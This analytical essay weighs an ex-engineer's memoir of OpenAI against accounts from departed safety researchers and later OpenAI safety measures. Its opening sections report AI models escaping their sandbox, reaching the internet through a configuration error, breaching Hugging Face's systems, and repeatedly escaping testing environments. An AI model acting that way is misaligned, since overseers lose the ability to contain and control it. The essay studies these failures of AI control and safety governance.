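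The later documents describe a company under much more pressure. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited a July incident involving itself and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also cited early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's highest threshold for cyberattack skills. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Six weeks later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs. It described as an aspiration full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk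 like those used in other dangerous industries.

In November OpenAI described its new safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company had halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. It had also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, or from staff use to public release.

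These decisions make the label "theoretical" look dated. By 2026 OpenAI was rating its models on their capacity for AI self-improvement, and it put GPT-6.2 Astra in the "High" tier, EconoTimes reported. In a policy statement that year, OpenAI repeated its chief scientist's view that self-improving AI calls for "extreme caution". A model escaping its sandbox is a failure of control that has already happened, though it is not an intelligence explosion and does not necessarily involve power-seeking.

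None of this proves that French-Owen misjudged OpenAI. By his account, the models of mid-2025 could work alone for minutes, and a level of safety effort that proved too low for later models may have been reasonable for them. The shift of resources in August 2026 only weakly supports his report that such risks had not been the focus, because a company may add staff to work it already takes seriously. The later safeguards came after specific incidents, so they are poor evidence of what OpenAI would have done without those incidents.

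OpenAI's approach to publication has changed more clearly. In September 2026 the company disclosed six new safety incidents and introduced a process for staff to report them, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). By November employees could propose an incident for public disclosure, and disputes went to the Safety Advisory Group. Some of the new openness follows from legislation. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework to explain how its practices fit laws in California and the European Union. On the day *Managing frontier AI risk* came out, EconoTimes reported that California had sued over at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their testing environments. That is the plaintiff's count, and it doesn't establish how many of the incidents OpenAI had kept quiet. Outsiders can learn from incident reports when a safeguard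 has failed, but to judge the safeguards that haven't failed yet, they would need the research French-Owen wanted OpenAI to release.

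## How the essay compares with other insider accounts of OpenAI

French-Owen modeled his essay on Nabeel Qureshi's *Reflections on Palantir*, an October 2024 retrospective on eight years at that company. Each man wrote warmly about a company that many outsiders distrusted. Qureshi recalled regular protests outside Palantir's office, and people who thought of its products as spy technology or worse. In a passage that the economics blog Marginal Revolution (2024) quoted, he had already named OpenAI and Anthropic as the main firms that combined intellectual grandiosity with intense competitiveness as Palantir had.

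Qureshi was in a better position to judge his employer than French-Owen was. He stayed for eight years and wrote about it the year after he left, while French-Owen stayed for 13 months and published his essay three weeks after leaving. French-Owen's memories were fresher, but he had little time to see how the decisions he described turned out.

Qureshi's readers also complained about his tone. The programmer Jacob Kaplan-Moss, in a note on *Reflections on Palantir*, called it "largely laudatory" and expected it to annoy most of his own readers. He told them to look past the praise to Qureshi's observations about what makes the company work. The same advice applies to French-Owen's essay, since a reader can use his description of how Codex came about without sharing his admiration for it.

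On Hacker News, the user pyman compared the essay with *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI, published two months earlier. pyman thought French-Owen had written a puff piece, and said that people outside the US were more sceptical after what Hao had revealed. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025), a review in The Nation, reports Hao's argument that OpenAI wants more than size or market share, and is creating a global force to rival the colonial powers of the past.

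pyman didn't name anything in the book that contradicts the essay, and the two hardly overlap. A company could have the ambitions Hao describes and still employ the well-meaning engineers French-Owen met. Her book is more useful as a check on his claim that political skill counts for little at OpenAI. He arrived six months after the board's fight with Altman, and a reporter who interviews people from both sides of such a fight will learn more about it than an engineer who missed it.

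Two insiders independently compared OpenAI to Facebook. French-Owen likens OpenAI to the early days of Meta, Facebook's parent company, because it had a hugely popular app, immature infrastructure and a wish to move fast. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), she compared its path to Facebook's as a warning about what OpenAI might do with the "archive of human candor" its users had given it. The two comparisons are compatible, since his is about engineering and hers is about the business model.

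### Accounts from people who worked on safety

Jan Leike, the signatories of a 2024 open letter and the policy researcher Miles Brundage spoke out before French-Owen published his essay, so they were not responding to it. Steven Adler criticised OpenAI before and after the essay appeared. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports that accompany new models, resigned more than a year after it.

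| Who | Work at OpenAI | Reason given for leaving | Main claim about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| French-Owen | Product engineer, May 2024 to June 2025 | Wanted a fresh start | Many people work on it, mostly on practical risks |
| Leike | Head of alignment, until May 2024 | Long disagreement with leaders over priorities | Safety had come second to products |
| Open letter, June 2024 | Eleven current and former staff | Does not apply | Confidentiality agreements stop staff from warning about risks |
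| Brundage | Head of AGI readiness, until October 2024 | To publish freely and be independent | No AI company is ready for AGI, and nor is the world |
| Adler | Safety work for about four years, until November 2024 | Announced his exit with a warning about the pace of AI | The public needs proof that OpenAI has fixed known harms |
| Robinson | Safety reports for 12 launches, three and a half years to 2026 | Too little care amid constant launches | Trial and error is no longer safe enough |

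AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

### What each job let its holder see

Leike took part in the arguments over how OpenAI should use its money and computing power. In the resignation statement that Fortune quoted in May 2024, he said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time". In his view, safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Part of the dispute was over OpenAI's 2023 promise to give the Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team never received the promised amount, according to a Fortune report cited in *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

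French-Owen joined in the month Leike left, so he could not have seen this happen. Nor would he have noticed it from his impression that many people worked on safety, because a researcher who can't get enough computing power to run an experiment still counts as working on safety.

Even members of Leike's team did not necessarily know about the dispute. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent a two-year leave at OpenAI, was on the team, and he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation had shocked him and others. He also wrote that OpenAI was splitting the team up and merging it into other teams, and that he would spend his remaining months trying to get a watermark for AI-generated text into use. So some of the people who had studied how to control very capable AI were still at the company when French-Owen arrived, working in other groups. That may be one reason safety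 work seemed widespread to him.

In August 2024, three months after French-Owen joined OpenAI, Fortune reported Daniel Kokotajlo's view that resignations had decimated the researchers working on AGI safety. Kokotajlo had left that spring and was judging from outside the company, but the article named eight departed researchers, including John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders. A newcomer in another department could easily have missed these departures while the company grew by about 2,000 people.

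The signatories of the open letter, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, had a different problem because they were limited in what they could say. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, but have little obligation to share it. Platformer complained that the signatories offered few details of their own. French-Owen's paragraph on safety also lacks detail, partly because he too had secrets to keep. He could be specific about chat messages and late nights without revealing anything valuable.

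Brundage led a team that advised on policies to prepare OpenAI and the wider world for AGI (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). Rosie Campbell, his closest colleague among those who left after him, had joined in 2021 to write safety rules for the service that lets programmers build on OpenAI's models. She later moved to policy research, including tests for dangerous abilities, so she had worked on both kinds of risk French-Owen describes. When she resigned after Brundage left and his team closed, she told colleagues she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year", according to a Futurism article headlined with her words. She also said she was glad the company had supported some neglected and slightly odd lines of research.

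Robinson saw more of French-Owen's period at OpenAI than any of the others, because his own three and a half years there covered all of it. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), so he would have known what each team had tested before a release and how much time it had.

None of these people was well placed to describe how engineers build a product. Leike's phrase "shiny products" shows that he resented the priority they received, but not how a team decides what to build or when to launch it. French-Owen can explain that, and his account makes Leike's complaint easier to understand. If a few engineers can start a project without permission and release it in seven weeks, safety staff have very little time to examine it.

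### Where they disagree

French-Owen and Leike agree about the facts more than their tone suggests. French-Owen wrote that theoretical risks were not the focus at OpenAI, and Leike resigned partly because he thought they should have been. French-Owen's remark about people who joined at different stages applies to both men. Leike joined when OpenAI was a research laboratory, while French-Owen joined after ChatGPT had turned it into a consumer business and did not see his own work lose priority.

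TweakTown's *OpenAI senior safety staffer leaves company to write unbiased warning* quotes Brundage as writing, "Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready". He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that being unready now is different from being on course to be unready when AGI arrives. His claim is also compatible with the essay, because a company can have a large safety staff and still be unready if nobody yet knows how to solve the problem.

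French-Owen's footnote, which attributes most leaders' departures to fast growth, is harder to reconcile with other insider accounts. Leike said he left because of a dispute over priorities. Brundage wanted to publish freely, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, which also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had offered to support his future work. These two cases don't refute the footnote, since it allows for other reasons, but it doesn't explain well why safety leaders in particular leave.

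Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left*, published in July 2026, listed a series of departures and closed teams. The latest to leave was Johannes Heidecke, who ran the company's safety teams. Earlier losses included Andrea Vallone, who had led safety research related to mental health, and the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded that February. Vallone worked on one of the practical risks French-Owen described, so the turnover was not limited to people worried about extinction. The list doesn't establish why each person left, and fast growth could account for some of the departures.

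Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, criticised the company over the practical risks that French-Owen thought it took most seriously. In January 2025 he wrote on X that the pace of AI development terrified him and that no laboratory knew how to align very capable AI. But in an essay for The New York Times that October, he wrote about ChatGPT users in mental-health crises and OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults. He argued that people should not have to take the company's word that it had dealt with such problems, and asked it to publish evidence.

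French-Owen listed self-harm among the risks that get attention, but attention doesn't guarantee results, so both men could be right. Adler's demand for evidence also resembles French-Owen's wish that OpenAI would publish more.

The clearest disagreement is with Robinson. French-Owen thought everyone he met at OpenAI was trying to do the right thing. Robinson similarly wrote in The Atlantic that his former colleagues "are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices", but added that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next and failing to take the care he thought it needed (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His account is better evidence for hinterlands' argument on Hacker News than any comment in that thread, because he knew the people, liked them and still thought the company was being careless.

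Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

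The two men differ partly because they wrote at different times. Robinson cited the breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents, which happened a year after French-Owen left. In 2025, a mistake by Codex usually produced bad code that a programmer could reject. Learning from errors is reasonable when they do so little harm, and a company building something new can't plan for every fault the way the operator of a familiar reactor can. This approach is much harder to defend when an error harms people who never agreed to take part in the test.

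The dates explain only part of the difference, because Robinson and French-Owen also disagree about whether a company building very capable AI should work like a start-up. French-Owen had praised OpenAI for acting quickly and changing direction at once, and Robinson condemned that way of working, not just one incident. Сизов (2026) wrote in *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*, a Ukrainian article based on TechCrunch's report, that much of the reporting on OpenAI had been about former colleagues losing trust in Altman, while Robinson's essay suggested that the company's problems were those of Silicon Valley in general.

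OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. A spokesperson also said the company was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Most of these measures are particular safeguards, while Robinson had complained about the culture that produces them. OpenAI gave a better answer that same week when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests. That decision is evidence that OpenAI doesn't always put speed first, though it came after the failures Robinson described.

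### Who writes about leaving

People who resign in protest are not typical employees, and neither are people who leave happily and publish long essays about it. Most colleagues of those who resigned in protest had similar information and stayed. A reader who discounts Leike or Robinson for being aggrieved should also discount French-Owen for having enjoyed himself. Each also had a professional reason for his view. French-Owen had just launched a product at great speed, and Robinson wanted more of the careful work he had spent years doing.

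Readers brought up Robinson's money, as they had French-Owen's. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reported that one X user wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and have sold. A Hacker News commenter joked that Robinson had made enough money to say what he liked, whereas commenters there had argued a year earlier that French-Owen's wealth gave him more reason to be polite. If money can explain both praise and criticism, it does not help readers judge which is accurate.

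Friends vouched for both men. Matias (2026) wrote on Mastodon that Robinson was among the wisest and most principled people he knew, and that his giving up on change from the inside deserved notice. Kokotajlo's refusal to sign the non-disparagement agreement is stronger proof of sincerity, though it doesn't make his forecast of OpenAI's behavior any more accurate. By refusing, he gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*.

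Employees who stay are the largest group, and the public hears the least from them. The day before Robinson's essay appeared, The Wall Street Journal reported that three safety researchers had left OpenAI. The company said it had parted with them for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, replied that the kind of information mattered a great deal and that OpenAI had disclosed too little about it. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they gave the remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they shared.

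The points these writers conceded against their own leanings are better evidence than their overall verdicts. French-Owen liked OpenAI but wrote that it published too little of its safety work. Brundage left with an offer of support from the company and still said it was not ready for AGI. Robinson thought its culture was broken but did not blame the people he had worked with.
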